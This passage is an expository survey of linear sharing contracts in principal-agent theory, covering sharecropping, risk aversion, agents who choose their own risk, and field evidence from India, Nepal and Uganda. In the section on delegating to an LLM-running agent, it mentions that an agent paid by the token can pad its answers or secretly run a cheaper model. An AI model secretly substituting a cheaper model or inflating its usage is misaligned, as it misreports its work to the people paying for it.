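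In Polinsky and Rubinfeld's lawsuit example, by contrast, the percentage that is best for the client also produces the first best. The lawyer works thirty hours for a 25% share and sixty hours for a one-third share. A client who knew this would offer one third, because she would keep two thirds of an expected $42,000, or $28,000, rather than three quarters of an expected $24,000, or $18,000.

### When the agent can combine activities

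The principal uses the same method for any finite number of actions. She finds the switching points, calculates (1 − α)R at each one, and picks the share that gives the largest value. This can become difficult when an action is a combination of many smaller choices.

Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, surveys such problems and gives an example with three activities, called A, B and C here. The agent can do any combination of them, and the combination determines the chance that a project succeeds. Suppose success is worth $100, and A, B and C cost $1.25, $3.75 and $12.50. A alone gives a 25% chance of success and B alone gives 50%, but together they give only 55%.

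| Agent's share | What he does | Chance of success | His cost | Principal's payoff at the lowest share in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Nothing | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 5% to 10% | A | 25% | $1.25 | $23.75 |
| 10% to 25% | B | 50% | $3.75 | $45.00 |
| 25% to 50% | A and B | 55% | $5.00 | $41.25 |
| 50% and above | A, B and C | 80% | $17.50 | $40.00 |

The agent does A at a share of 8%, drops it at 15%, and takes it up again at 30%. He does A first because it is the cheapest way to get some chance of success. Once he is doing B, A adds only five percentage points, worth $5. A costs him a quarter of that, so he adds it only once his share reaches 25%. The principal does best at a share of 10%, where the agent does only B. A larger share cannot lower the reward, but it can reduce a particular activity that the reward depends on, so a principal who watched only that activity would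 wrongly conclude that raising the share had done harm.

Three activities can be combined in eight ways, and twenty in more than a million. The number of combinations hardly matters if each activity adds a fixed amount to the chance of success regardless of the others. The agent then takes up each activity when his share reaches its cost divided by its contribution, so with twenty activities his choice changes at most twenty times as the share rises. When activities overlap, it can change many more times. Feldman reports that under ordinary diminishing returns, where each activity adds less the more the agent is already doing, in some cases every possible combination is the agent's best response to some share. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can find the best share in all such cases, or even one that is sure to earn the principal some fixed fraction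 of the most she could get.

These results concern specially constructed worst cases. When there are few switching points, a simple search finds them all. The principal works out which action the agent would choose at a low share and at a high one, then calculates the share at which those two actions would leave him equally well off. If he would choose a third action at that share, she repeats the search on either side of it.

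### Effort that varies smoothly

Often the agent can vary his effort continuously. Let a be his effort, measured so that the reward is R = a, and let the cost be c = a^k/k, where k is greater than 1. The number k describes how fast the cost rises with effort. Doubling his effort multiplies the cost by four if k = 2 and by eight if k = 3.

The agent maximises αa − a^k/k. One more unit of effort brings him α and costs him a^(k−1), so he stops where

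a^(k−1) = α.

His pay is αa. Substituting a^(k−1) for α turns this into a^k, which is k times his cost. The principal keeps the reward minus the pay, a − a^k, and this is largest where k·a^(k−1) = 1. Since a^(k−1) is the share, her best share is

α = 1/k.

When k = 2, the principal pays the agent a half share. The agent then chooses effort a = 1/2, half the welfare-maximising level of a = 1, where the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal product. Welfare is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, which is 75% of the first best of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

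| k | Principal's best share, 1/k | Effort as a percentage of the first-best effort | Principal's payoff as a percentage of first-best welfare | Agent's payoff, likewise | Welfare, likewise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 44% | 30% | 74% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 58% | 19% | 77% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 77% | 77% | 8% | 85% |

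As k rises from 1.5 to 10, the best share falls from two thirds to a tenth, but welfare stays between 74% and 85% of the first best. Welfare never falls below 2/e of the first best, or about 74%, which it approaches as k approaches 1.

The share the principal picks depends on k because k determines how strongly the agent responds. If the principal doubles the share, the agent's effort quadruples when k is 1.5, doubles when k is 2, and rises by only 19% when k is 5. The principal therefore has little reason to offer a large share when k is high.

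This can be put without reference to any particular cost function. Let e be the percentage by which the reward rises when the share rises by 1% (from 50% to 50.5%, say). A small increase in the share costs the principal that increase on all the reward she was already getting, and she keeps a fraction 1 − α of whatever the increase adds. At her best share these two amounts are equal, which gives

α = e/(1 + e).

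If e is 1, the principal should pay half, and if e is 1/4, she should pay a fifth. In the family of costs above, e is 1/(k − 1), so the share is again 1/k. An employer who must raise wages to attract more workers has the same problem, because the higher wage also has to go to everyone already employed.

The principal's best share, 1/k, doesn't depend on the value of the work. If each unit of effort became worth twice as much, the agent would work harder at any given share, but the best share would stay the same. It would also stay the same if the agent's cost doubled for every level of effort.

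*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the reasoning to an agent who divides his effort among several tasks and receives a separate rate of pay for each. Suppose that multiplying all his efforts by t multiplies his cost by t^k. The principal then pays k times the agent's cost for any combination of efforts she induces. She therefore chooses as if she were doing the work herself and every cost were k times its true size. With k = 2, half of what she pays reimburses the agent's cost and the other half is his profit.

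### What the two still disagree about

Suppose a unit of effort is worth $800 to the principal and effort a costs the agent 400a² dollars, which is the k = 2 case scaled up.

| Share | Reward | Agent's cost | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $200 | $25 | $25 | $150 | $175 |
| 50% | $400 | $100 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| 75% | $600 | $225 | $225 | $150 | $375 |
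| 100% | $800 | $400 | $400 | $0 | $400 |

Once the parties have agreed on 50%, each additional dollar of reward gives each of them 50 cents. Both like a larger reward, and nothing in the contract gives the agent a reason to do damage. He stops at $400 because the next dollar would cost him more than 50 cents to produce. The principal would like him to continue because she doesn't bear that cost.

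They also disagree about the share. The agent always wants a larger one, but the principal does not, even when it would increase total welfare. Moving from 50% to 75% would add $200 to the reward and $125 to the cost, so welfare would rise by $75. The principal would keep a quarter of the extra $200 ($50) but pay the agent another quarter of the original $400 ($100), leaving her $50 worse off and him $125 better off.

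The agent could compensate the principal for a higher share and still come out ahead. He would do so through a fixed fee, as when the principal sells him the project, but limited liability rules this out. Because the share both motivates the agent and divides the money, the principal sets it below the level that would maximize welfare in order to keep more for herself. Welfare is highest at a share of 1, but she gets nothing there, so she will choose a lower share if any would give her a profit.

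The principal can still sometimes reach the first best. If the agent has only a few distinct actions, he may already choose the best of them at a moderate share, as with the lawsuit.

### An agent that chooses a language model

The agent may choose which tool to use as well as how hard to work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study an AI agent that answers questions for the principal by running a large language model. The agent chooses which model to run and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to let it produce. The principal sees only how many answers are right.

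Language model services commonly charge by the token. An agent paid this way earns more by producing longer answers, and it keeps the savings if it secretly runs a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson instead give the agent a share α of the value of its answers and make it pay for its own tokens.

For a given model, they assume that x tokens per question yield an accuracy of

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−rx)).

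M is the accuracy the model would approach with an unlimited budget, and r is how quickly it gets there. The first tokens help a great deal and later ones add less and less. Let p be the cost of a token, measured in the same units as the value of one percentage point of accuracy. The agent maximises αM(1 − e^(−rx)) − px, and it adds tokens until the next one brings in no more than it costs:

αMr·e^(−rx) = p.

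The very first token brings in αMr. If that is less than p, the agent spends nothing. The model therefore becomes worth running only when the share exceeds

τ = p/(Mr).

Above this threshold the agent uses ln(α/τ)/r tokens and reaches an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α). The principal keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is largest at

α = √τ.

Suppose τ is 0.04. The agent starts work at a share of 4%, and the principal's best share is 20%. At that share, accuracy is 80% of the model's ceiling, compared with 96% at the first best, and welfare is about 88% of the first best.

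If tokens cost a quarter as much, the threshold would fall to 1% and the principal would pay only 10%. The same would happen if a right answer became four times as valuable to her, because τ depends on the cost of a token relative to that value. Under the 1/k rule, the stakes did not affect the share. They do here because accuracy has a ceiling. When the stakes are high relative to the cost of tokens, the agent is already close to the ceiling, and a larger share would raise accuracy very little.

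With two models, the agent compares the most it could earn from each. Suppose the stronger model has a higher ceiling and more expensive tokens. If its threshold is no higher than the weaker model's, the agent prefers the stronger model at every share where either is worth running. Otherwise, as the share rises, the agent starts with the weaker model and may switch to the stronger one at a larger share, θ, where it would earn the same from both. A switch occurs below a share of 1 only if the stronger model also yields more welfare. There is no simple formula for θ, but it is easy to compute numerically.

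The principal can then pay for the weaker model, ideally at the square root of its threshold, or for the stronger one. If the stronger model's √τ is below θ, paying √τ would get her the weaker model, so she has to pay θ to get the stronger one.

### Testing the switching share

To estimate the curves, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small open-weight models, two each from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, on 2,962 medium-difficulty competition problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. For each model, they recorded how many questions it answered correctly within each number of tokens. The curve fitted the data closely once they allowed for a burn-in, an initial stretch of tokens that yields no right answers. Burn-in adds a fixed cost to using a model, so the agent needs a larger share before it will run one at all.

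On MATH, the fitted accuracy ceiling was 50% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 82% for the one with 3 billion. The researchers set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller one's. The agent is then predicted to switch from the smaller model to the larger one at a share of 0.367. Just below that share, the curves imply that the agent runs the smaller model for about 700 tokens and gets 47% of the questions right. Just above it, the agent runs the larger model for about 590 tokens and gets 70% right. It uses fewer tokens after the switch, but each costs four times as much, so its total cost still rises, as the proof at the start requires.

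The large model's √τ is about 0.23, but at that share the agent would still use the small one. The principal's best share is therefore the switching point. She keeps about 45 points of accuracy there, compared with 37 at the small model's own best share of about 0.14. Welfare at the switching point is about 95% of the first best.

Sreenivas and Larson then tested whether an agent that did not know the curves would find the same switching share. Their agent was a bandit algorithm, a program that tries the available options and gradually favours those that have paid best. In each of 2,000 rounds it received a random share, picked a model and one of 21 token budgets, and earned its share of the score on 16 questions. These are the predicted and learned switching shares for the four pairs of models that had a predicted switch on both benchmarks:

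| Weaker and stronger model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma E2B and Gemma E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

For two further pairs, the theory predicted a switch only on MMLU-Pro. In all ten cases with a predicted switch, the learned share was within 16% of the prediction. In four other cases, the theory correctly predicted that the agent would never switch. A second bandit algorithm, playing the principal against the trained agent, also settled close to the theory's recommended share.

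The agreement is good, but the test was fairly easy. The predictions came from curves fitted to the same sets of questions on which the agent later practised. The researchers also gave the algorithm the terms α and ln α, which appear in the formula for its best payoff, although a version without this help showed similar trends after more rounds. They used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. They also chose the price of the stronger model's tokens, in most cases so that a switch would occur. The switching shares are therefore little help in deciding what percentage a real customer should offer.

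Language models made the agent's decisions less well than the bandit algorithm did. The researchers told three larger models, with 31 to 70 billion parameters, to maximise profit, and showed each the results of its last 20 rounds. All three chose the stronger Llama model more often as the share rose, but two also chose it too often at low shares. All three bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable, and past the switching point they hardly bought more as the share rose. A principal who set the share by the formula would get less accuracy from these agents than she expected.

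Checking the answers was free and exact in these experiments because both benchmarks come with answer keys. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking would not change the best share, since the principal pays it whatever the share is, but it would make some tasks not worth delegating. With a single model and no burn-in, she gains from the contract only if checking costs less than M(1 − √τ)². If the cost of checking depended on the quality of the answer, the best share would generally change.

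## What risk does to the share

A farmer's crop may bring in $80,000 in a good year and $40,000 in a bad one, however hard he works. A labourer on a flat wage earns $30,000 in both. A tenant who gets half the crop earns $40,000 or $20,000, and a tenant who keeps the whole crop but pays a cash rent of $30,000 earns $50,000 or $10,000. If good and bad years are equally likely, all three earn $30,000 on average.

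The labourer bears no risk, but he also gains nothing by working harder. The cash tenant keeps the full return on his work but also bears all the risk from the weather. A principal who raises the agent's share to motivate him also exposes him to more risk.

A risk-neutral agent needs no extra pay for bearing risk. But most people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a lower average income in return for a steadier one. A risk-averse agent will turn down a risky contract unless it pays more on average than a safe one, so the principal must pay extra for the risk she puts on him.

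### The best share for a risk-averse agent

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, supplied the model behind the standard formula for the best share. Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on linear contracts, derives the formula from these assumptions:

- Output is y = a + ε. Here a is the agent's effort and ε is luck, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ².
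- The agent's pay is s + αy, a salary plus a share, and the salary can be negative.
- Effort costs him ca²/2, where the number c describes how costly effort is.
- The principal is risk-neutral. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, r, which means that he would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble whether he was rich or poor.

An agent of this kind gets utility −e^(−rz) from an income of z after effort costs. If z is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, his expected utility is −e^(−r(m − rv/2)), the same as he would get from a certain income of m − rv/2. The amount he would give up for certainty, rv/2, is his risk premium.

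The variance of his pay is α²σ², so his risk premium is rα²σ²/2. Halving the share cuts the premium to a quarter. Suppose r is 0.00002 per dollar and the crop's value has a standard deviation of $20,000, as in the example above. The risk premium is then about $4,000 for the cash tenant and $1,000 for the tenant on a half share.

The agent chooses his effort to maximise

s + αa − ca²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

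One more unit of effort earns him α and costs him ca, so he stops at a = α/c. Neither r nor σ² affects this choice, because the risk he bears depends on his share and not on his effort. At any given share, he works as hard as a risk-neutral agent would.

The principal sets the salary just high enough for him to accept. That makes her payoff equal to welfare minus whatever he could earn elsewhere, so she wants the share that gives the highest welfare. Substituting a = α/c, welfare is

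W = α/c − α²/(2c) − rσ²α²/2.

The three terms are expected output, the cost of effort and the risk premium. Welfare is highest where 1/c − α/c − rσ²α = 0, which gives

α = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

With c = 1 and rσ² = 1, the best share is one half.

| Share | Expected output | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Welfare | Welfare with a risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.219 |
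| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

If the agent were not risk-averse, the principal would sell him the project and welfare would be 0.5, but his risk aversion limits it to 0.25. Half of the loss is the risk premium, and the other half comes from the agent working less than he would at a share of 1. If the principal gave him a share of 1 anyway, the risk premium would cancel the entire gain from his work, leaving welfare at zero.

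The best share is always below 1 if the agent is risk-averse and luck affects the outcome. At a share of 1, the burden of the last unit of effort equals the value of what it produces, so a slightly smaller share loses almost no net benefit from effort but noticeably reduces the risk. The best share is also always above zero. A small share adds hardly any risk, because the risk premium depends on the square of the share, while the first units of effort produce far more value than the burden they place on the agent.

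In the previous section, the principal kept the share low because limited liability prevented her from recovering money through a fee. Here the salary divides the money, so only risk keeps the share below 1. Doubling the cost of effort, c, lowers the share here, though it did not in that section's smooth-effort example. As Holmström explains, 1/c measures how strongly the agent responds to a larger share. When c is high, raising the share adds risk but brings little extra effort.

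Whether the agent receives a salary or pays a fee also depends on rcσ². In the example, if the agent could earn nothing elsewhere, he would get a half share and no salary. If rcσ² were 1/3, his share would be 75% and he would pay a fee of 3/16. If it were 3, his share would be 25% and he would receive a salary of 1/16.

The best share is larger if the principal can remove some of the luck from the agent's pay. Suppose the yields on neighbouring farms account for three quarters of the variance in a tenant's yield. If the principal pays him according to how his yield compares with the one his neighbours' yields predict, rσ² falls from 1 to 0.25. The best share then rises from 50% to 80%, and welfare rises from 0.25 to 0.4. But Holmström warns that comparing people who work together discourages them from cooperating. He also advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives'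 pay, because they should take those prices into account when they invest.

Few other versions of the problem have such a simple solution. In *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025) used this version to check a program that searches for good contracts numerically. The program recovered the known answers, and they propose using it for cases with no formula, such as pay that rises along an S-shaped curve.

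### Sharecropping as a compromise

Stiglitz (1974) argued in *Incentives and Risk Sharing in Sharecropping* that the usual objection to sharecropping, which Adam Smith had raised, leaves out the risk that the landlord bears for the tenant.

In his model, the landlord is risk-neutral, the worker is risk-averse, and output depends on both effort and the weather. If the landlord could specify and enforce the worker's effort, she would pay him a flat wage and bear all the risk herself. If she could not enforce effort but the worker were risk-neutral, he would rent the land for a fixed fee and keep the whole crop. When effort is unenforceable and the worker is risk-averse, the worker's best share of the crop lies strictly between 0 and 1. It increases with how strongly his effort responds to it and decreases with how much he dislikes risk.

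Sharecropping is explained by risk together with effort that nobody can check. Stiglitz shows that if effort were fixed, a mixture of wage work and rented land could spread the risk just as well as sharecropping. A worker who split his time equally between the two would bear half the risk of a cash tenant. But if nobody could check his effort, he would have good reason to save it for the rented land, whereas a crop share gives him the same incentive on every plot.

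Effort on a farm is also hard to write into a contract. Stiglitz points out that a landlord might count the weeds a worker pulls, but one worker can pull only the easy weeds from two acres while another clears one acre completely. The worker must also decide what to do if it rains just before the harvest. Comparing sharecropping with a wage contract that specifies all this and costs nothing to enforce ignores the problem that led to sharecropping.

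If the landlord dislikes risk too, she will want the tenant to bear more of it. With risk aversion r for the tenant and q for the landlord, the same method as before gives

α = (1 + qcσ²)/(1 + (r + q)cσ²).

When c = 1 and both rσ² and qσ² are 1, the tenant's share is two thirds instead of one half. As the weather becomes less predictable, his share approaches q/(r + q), the division that would spread the risk best if effort did not matter. That division is even if the two parties are equally cautious. In this theory, the share depends on how much risk there is and who can bear it, and economists have tested this link on farms.

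### Why the best contract might be a straight line

The formula's derivation covers only linear contracts. In that one-shot model, a principal who could use any contract would do better with a very different one. James Mirrlees found that she can come as close as she likes to the first best by paying a flat wage and punishing the agent severely if output falls below a very low threshold. Georgiadis calls this the "shoot-the-agent" contract.

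It works because extremely bad results are strong evidence of low effort. Suppose the agent chooses an effort of 0 or 1 and luck has a standard deviation of 1. An output of 0 is 1.65 times as likely if he chose 0 as if he chose 1, an output of −4 is 90 times as likely, and an output of −9 is more than 13,000 times as likely. With a low enough threshold, the principal almost never punishes an agent who works, so the agent bears almost no risk, but a harsh enough punishment still deters him from shirking.

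Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. The punishment has to become harsher without limit as the threshold falls, and the argument depends entirely on the far tail of the bell curve. He traces the problem to an imbalance in the model, in which the principal can set a different payment for every possible result while the agent makes a single choice before learning anything.

Real agents can see how they are doing and adjust. A salesperson who is far short of her monthly target with two days left does best to hold back her remaining orders to get a head start on next month. She has the same reason to wait if she has already met the target. Under a plain commission, one more sale earns her the same amount however much she has already sold.

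Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore let the agent act repeatedly. In one version, he makes either one sale or none in each period and chooses his effort after seeing all his past results. The principal can base his final pay on the entire record, including the order of the sales. If the agent has constant absolute risk aversion and his cost of effort is equivalent to a cost in money, her best contract pays him the same base amount each period plus the same bonus per sale, so his total pay is a linear function of his total sales.

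Good luck makes the agent richer but doesn't change how he feels about risk, so he sees the rest of the job as he saw the whole job on the first day. The principal has no reason to change the bonus, and the agent has no reason to change his effort. In the continuous-time version, output drifts upwards at a rate set by the agent's effort, while small random shocks push it up and down. The best contract is again linear in the final total, with the share given by the formula, and the agent works at a constant rate.

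Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the result partly to the agent's many possible strategies, which would let him exploit a more complicated contract. Carroll argues instead that the linear contract comes from the model's stationary structure, because with constant absolute risk aversion the best incentives from any moment onwards don't depend on what happened before. Hellwig and Schmidt similarly observe in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (2001) that manipulation plays no role in much of the original analysis.

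Hellwig and Schmidt also point out that most of the original results concern a weaker kind of linearity. If each period can bring a profit of 0, 1 or 2, the best contract sets a payment for each of these three outcomes and pays the agent the sum over all periods. It can pay a different amount for two periods with a profit of 1 than for one period with 0 and one with 2, although the total profit is the same. To get pay that is approximately linear in total profit, they assume that the principal sees only the final total, that the agent can secretly destroy profit, and that the periods are short.

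Carroll's reading seems right, and it limits what the theorem can explain. If effort were worth more in December than in June, or if a lucky agent became more willing to take risks, the best bonus for a sale would usually change over the year. However, Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, obtain similarly simple contracts without assuming constant risk aversion. They assume instead that the agent sees each period's luck before he acts. The contract must then motivate him whatever his luck, not just on average, which leaves the principal far fewer contracts to choose from. Carroll's own worst-case argument for linear contracts does not need a stationary job.

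### When the agent chooses the risk

So far the job has fixed σ², but a tenant who picks his own crop partly chooses how much risk to take. Stiglitz notes that a landlord who doesn't mind risk wants the crop with the highest expected output, while a share tenant will accept lower expected output to reduce risk.

Suppose the risky crop from the opening example averages $60,000, and a hardier one brings in $58,500 whatever the weather. After subtracting his $1,000 risk premium, the tenant values half of the risky crop at $29,000. Half of the hardy crop is worth $29,250 to him, so he plants that. The tenant gains $250, but the landlord loses $750 on average. The tenant bears his whole risk premium but only half of the lost output, so he is more cautious than is best for the two of them combined.

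Other contracts can make an agent reckless. Suppose a fund manager gets a bonus of 10 if her result reaches 100, and nothing otherwise. Near the end of the year, she is on track for 90. She could accept that and get no bonus, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 0. The gamble leaves her expected result at 90 but raises her expected bonus from 0 to 9.

In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) study an agent who can add noise of this kind at no cost as long as it leaves the average unchanged. In their main model, the agent exerts effort, privately sees what result he is heading for, and then decides whether to gamble. He gains by gambling wherever a straight line between two points on the payment curve passes above the curve.

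The manager can turn any result x below 100 into an x% chance of reaching 100. Her expected bonus is therefore a tenth of x, the same as a 10% share of results up to 100. If her employer paid her that share directly, she would work just as hard and have no reason to gamble. Barron and colleagues prove that the principal can always replace a contract that gives the agent a reason to gamble with one that does not, without becoming worse off.

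That leaves contracts in which pay rises with results either in a straight line or along a curve that flattens out. For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, they show that a straight line is best, possibly with a fixed payment added. If the agent couldn't gamble, the principal would prefer to concentrate his pay on the highest results, which motivates him cheaply, but such a contract fails when he can gamble. A curve that flattens out also deters gambling, but some straight line always motivates the agent better and leaves the principal with less risk.

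Under a 10% share, the manager who is heading for 90 gets 9 if she plays it safe. If she gambles, she gets 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which also averages 9. A risk-neutral agent neither gains nor loses from added noise, so the share gives her no reason to avoid it. A risk-averse principal has to hope that nothing else, such as excitement or reputation, leads the manager to gamble.

An agent can also gain by moving sales from one month to another. Suppose a salesperson earns 5% on the first $100,000 of monthly sales and 15% on anything above that. If he sells $100,000 in each of two months, he earns $10,000. If he books all $200,000 in one month, he earns $20,000. A flat 10% would pay him $20,000 either way. Barron and colleagues show that when the pay schedule stays the same over time, shifting output between dates is equivalent to gambling, so their argument for a linear schedule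 applies here too.

The straight-line result depends on the agent being risk-neutral and on gambling being free. If gambling has a cost that rises with the variance, the best contract can curve upwards a little, because a slight gain from gambling no longer covers the cost. If the agent is risk-averse, the principal only has to make sure that the agent's utility does not curve upwards as output rises to deter him from gambling. The best contract may then make his utility rise in a straight line at low output and flatten out at high output, in which case his pay generally doesn't follow a straight line.

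The best contract also depends on which gambles the agent can take. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) also study a manager who controls the riskiness of a portfolio, and find that under general conditions the best contract is a fixed bonus for a return above a threshold. Barron and colleagues, whose model rules out such a bonus, attribute the difference to the range of gambles. Their agent can add any noise that preserves the average, while Palomino and Prat's manager chooses from a restricted family of risks. A bonus is therefore more dangerous when the agent can tailor a gamble to it.

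### Gains without losses

An agent may take a share of profits but pay nothing towards losses, because he has no money or the law protects him. His pay is then the same for every loss but rises with profits, which gives him a reason to gamble even though he has an ordinary share of every profit.

Suppose a risk-neutral agent gets 20% of any profit. He can choose a safe project that earns 20, or a gamble that gains 50 or loses 50 with equal probability. These are the average payoffs under that contract, and under one that pays him 20% of the amount by which the result exceeds −50:

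| Project | Agent, 20% of profits only | Principal | Agent, 20% of the result plus 50 | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| Gamble | 5 | −5 | 10 | −10 |

When the agent shares only in profits, he takes the gamble, although it earns 20 less on average than the safe project. Under the other contract, his pay falls at a constant rate as the result worsens, down to the worst possible result, so he chooses the safe project. But the principal has to pay him 10 more than his ordinary share of that project, and keeps 6 instead of 16.

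A kink in the contract can help the principal when the agent cannot gamble. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, study an agent who sees his luck before he chooses his effort and cannot add noise of his own. A straight share gets the same effort from him whatever his luck. A contract that pays nothing for very low results and then rises in a straight line can get that effort for less, because it doesn't pay him for results he would reach without working. Limited liability therefore pushes the principal towards a flat section at the bottom of the contract, which an agent who could gamble would exploit.

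The cost of keeping the contract linear depends on how much the agent could lose. If the worst possible result in the example were −100, a contract paying the agent 20% of everything above that level would pay him 24 for the safe project, which earns only 20. The principal would have to reduce his share. Barron and colleagues find that as the worst possible result falls without limit, the effort worth paying for falls to zero.

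## What happened when real shares differed or were changed

A principal choosing a share needs to know how much more the agent will produce if she raises it. The theory implies only that a risk-neutral agent will not produce less. Evidence from real contracts is hard to interpret because people do not assign shares at random. A landlord may give the best terms to her most capable tenant, or farm her best land herself. A farmer with a larger share may then grow more because of skill or better land rather than the share.

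### Marshall's prediction and Cheung's reply

In 1890 Alfred Marshall argued that a tenant who gives up half of his crop will not put labour or capital into the land unless it returns at least twice what it costs him. Suppose one more day of weeding would add $20 to the crop, and the tenant values the day at $12. His half of the gain is $10, so he skips the weeding, even though it would leave him and the landlord $8 better off together.

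Steven Cheung replied in 1969 that the landlord need not leave this decision to the tenant. She can write the extra day into the lease and check that he works it. He loses $2 on that day, but he will still sign if the lease as a whole pays him as much as he could earn elsewhere. Sharecropped land would then get as much labour as owner-farmed land, and the share would determine only how the crop is divided.

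Cheung's argument depends on the assumption that landlords can make tenants work as agreed at no cost, as course notes from NC State University (2017) point out. A tenant whose landlord dictates his work is effectively a wage labourer, so it is unclear why she would pay him in crops. The notes also mention a less costly form of enforcement, in which the tenant works harder than his share alone would justify because he fears that the landlord will not renew his lease.

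If Marshall was right, a farmer who works some land of his own and some land on shares will put less into the sharecropped land, whereas if Cheung was right, he will treat both the same.

### The same farmer on two kinds of land

Simply comparing owners with sharecroppers shows little about the effect of their shares. *Moral Hazard* (2019), by Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, describes a 1971 study of India by Rao, in which farms worked by their owners had higher output than sharecropped ones. Much of the gap came from differences in farm size, and once Rao adjusted for size, the sharecropped farms had higher output.

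Shaban (1987), in *Testing between Competing Models of Sharecropping*, used detailed records from eight Indian villages where most tenants also owned some land. He compared the inputs and output on a household's own plots with those on the plots it sharecropped. The farmer's skill, wealth and caution are the same on both, so they cannot explain any difference. Inputs and output were higher on the owned land, and the differences were sizable and statistically significant, as Marshall would have expected. Mamat, Baharumshah and colleagues (2021) applied Shaban's method in two villages on the plains of Nepal and also found that farmers used inputs less intensively on sharecropped land.

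This method holds the farmer constant but not the land. Rented plots may be worse in unrecorded ways, and fertilizer and labour may yield less on poor soil. A farmer may also have spent years improving his own field because he knew he would keep it. That difference would come from secure possession, not the crop share, since he would also neglect a field he rented for cash, where he would keep the whole crop. Burchardi and colleagues cite several later papers that raise such concerns about same-household comparisons.

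A land reform in West Bengal raised the legal crop share of registered tenants and also made it harder for landlords to evict them. Farm output rose, but here too it is unclear, according to Burchardi and colleagues, how much of the increase came from the larger share and how much from the protection from eviction.

### A crop share changed by lottery

To isolate the effect of the share, Burchardi and colleagues worked with BRAC, a development organisation that was leasing plots of about half an acre to young women in Uganda who wanted to start farming. As the landlord, BRAC gave each tenant seeds and training and took half of the crop. The average tenant was 21 years old and had eight years of schooling.

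In 2014, 304 tenants in 237 villages signed leases on these terms, and BRAC telephoned them afterward. Some tenants kept the original contract. Others learned that a lottery had selected them for a better one, which let them keep 75% of the crop. A third group still kept 50% but would also get a payment at harvest, however much they grew. The payment was fixed at 25% of a typical harvest for half of this group, and was either 20% or 30%, with equal chances, for the rest.

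All the tenants had signed up for half the crop, so the larger share had not attracted the tenants who got it. The payments help separate the effect of a larger share from the effect of being richer. A tenant who keeps 75% of her crop earns more from each extra sack, but she also expects to be richer, which might by itself change how she farms. A tenant with the harvest payment is also richer, but she earns no more from an extra sack than before.

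Tenants who owe half of their crop gain more by hiding some of it than tenants who owe a quarter. The researchers therefore sent agriculture students to the fields shortly before harvest to estimate the yield of small sample squares. The effects were much smaller in the tenants' own reports of their output than in the students' estimates.

The control group grew crops worth $95 on average, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The table shows how much each of the other groups differed from that figure, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

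| Contract | Difference in output | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the crop | +$56 | $20 to $93 |
| 50% and a harvest payment of either kind | +$5 | −$28 to $39 |
| 50% and a fixed payment | +$18 | −$32 to $69 |
| 50% and an uncertain payment | −$7 | −$38 to $24 |

Raising the tenant's share from 50% to 75% raised output by about 60%. Extra income alone, given as a fixed payment, did little. This counts against the idea that tenants with the larger share worked harder out of gratitude, since the tenants given the payment had also received an unexpected gift. However, the evidence on income is weaker than the evidence on the share. The payment's estimated effect was about a third as large as the larger share's, and the experiment was too small to distinguish reliably between the two.

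Tenants in every group reported working about 17 hours a week on the plot, so the extra output did not come from tenants working longer hours. Those with the larger share spent more than twice as much on fertilizer, though only about $2 instead of $1, and their households owned farm tools worth about 30% more. They also had eight more days of unpaid help over the season than the control group's 12.5, mostly from family and friends. The effects on fertilizer and tools are less certain than the effect on output, because they could disappear under fairly moderate assumptions about the tenants whom the researchers failed to interview.

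Tenants with the larger share also took more risk. They grew more maize, peanuts and tomatoes, whose yields depend heavily on rain, but not significantly more beans, which are safer. Peanuts accounted for more than half of the additional output. These tenants' harvests varied more from plot to plot and responded more than twice as strongly to good or bad weather.

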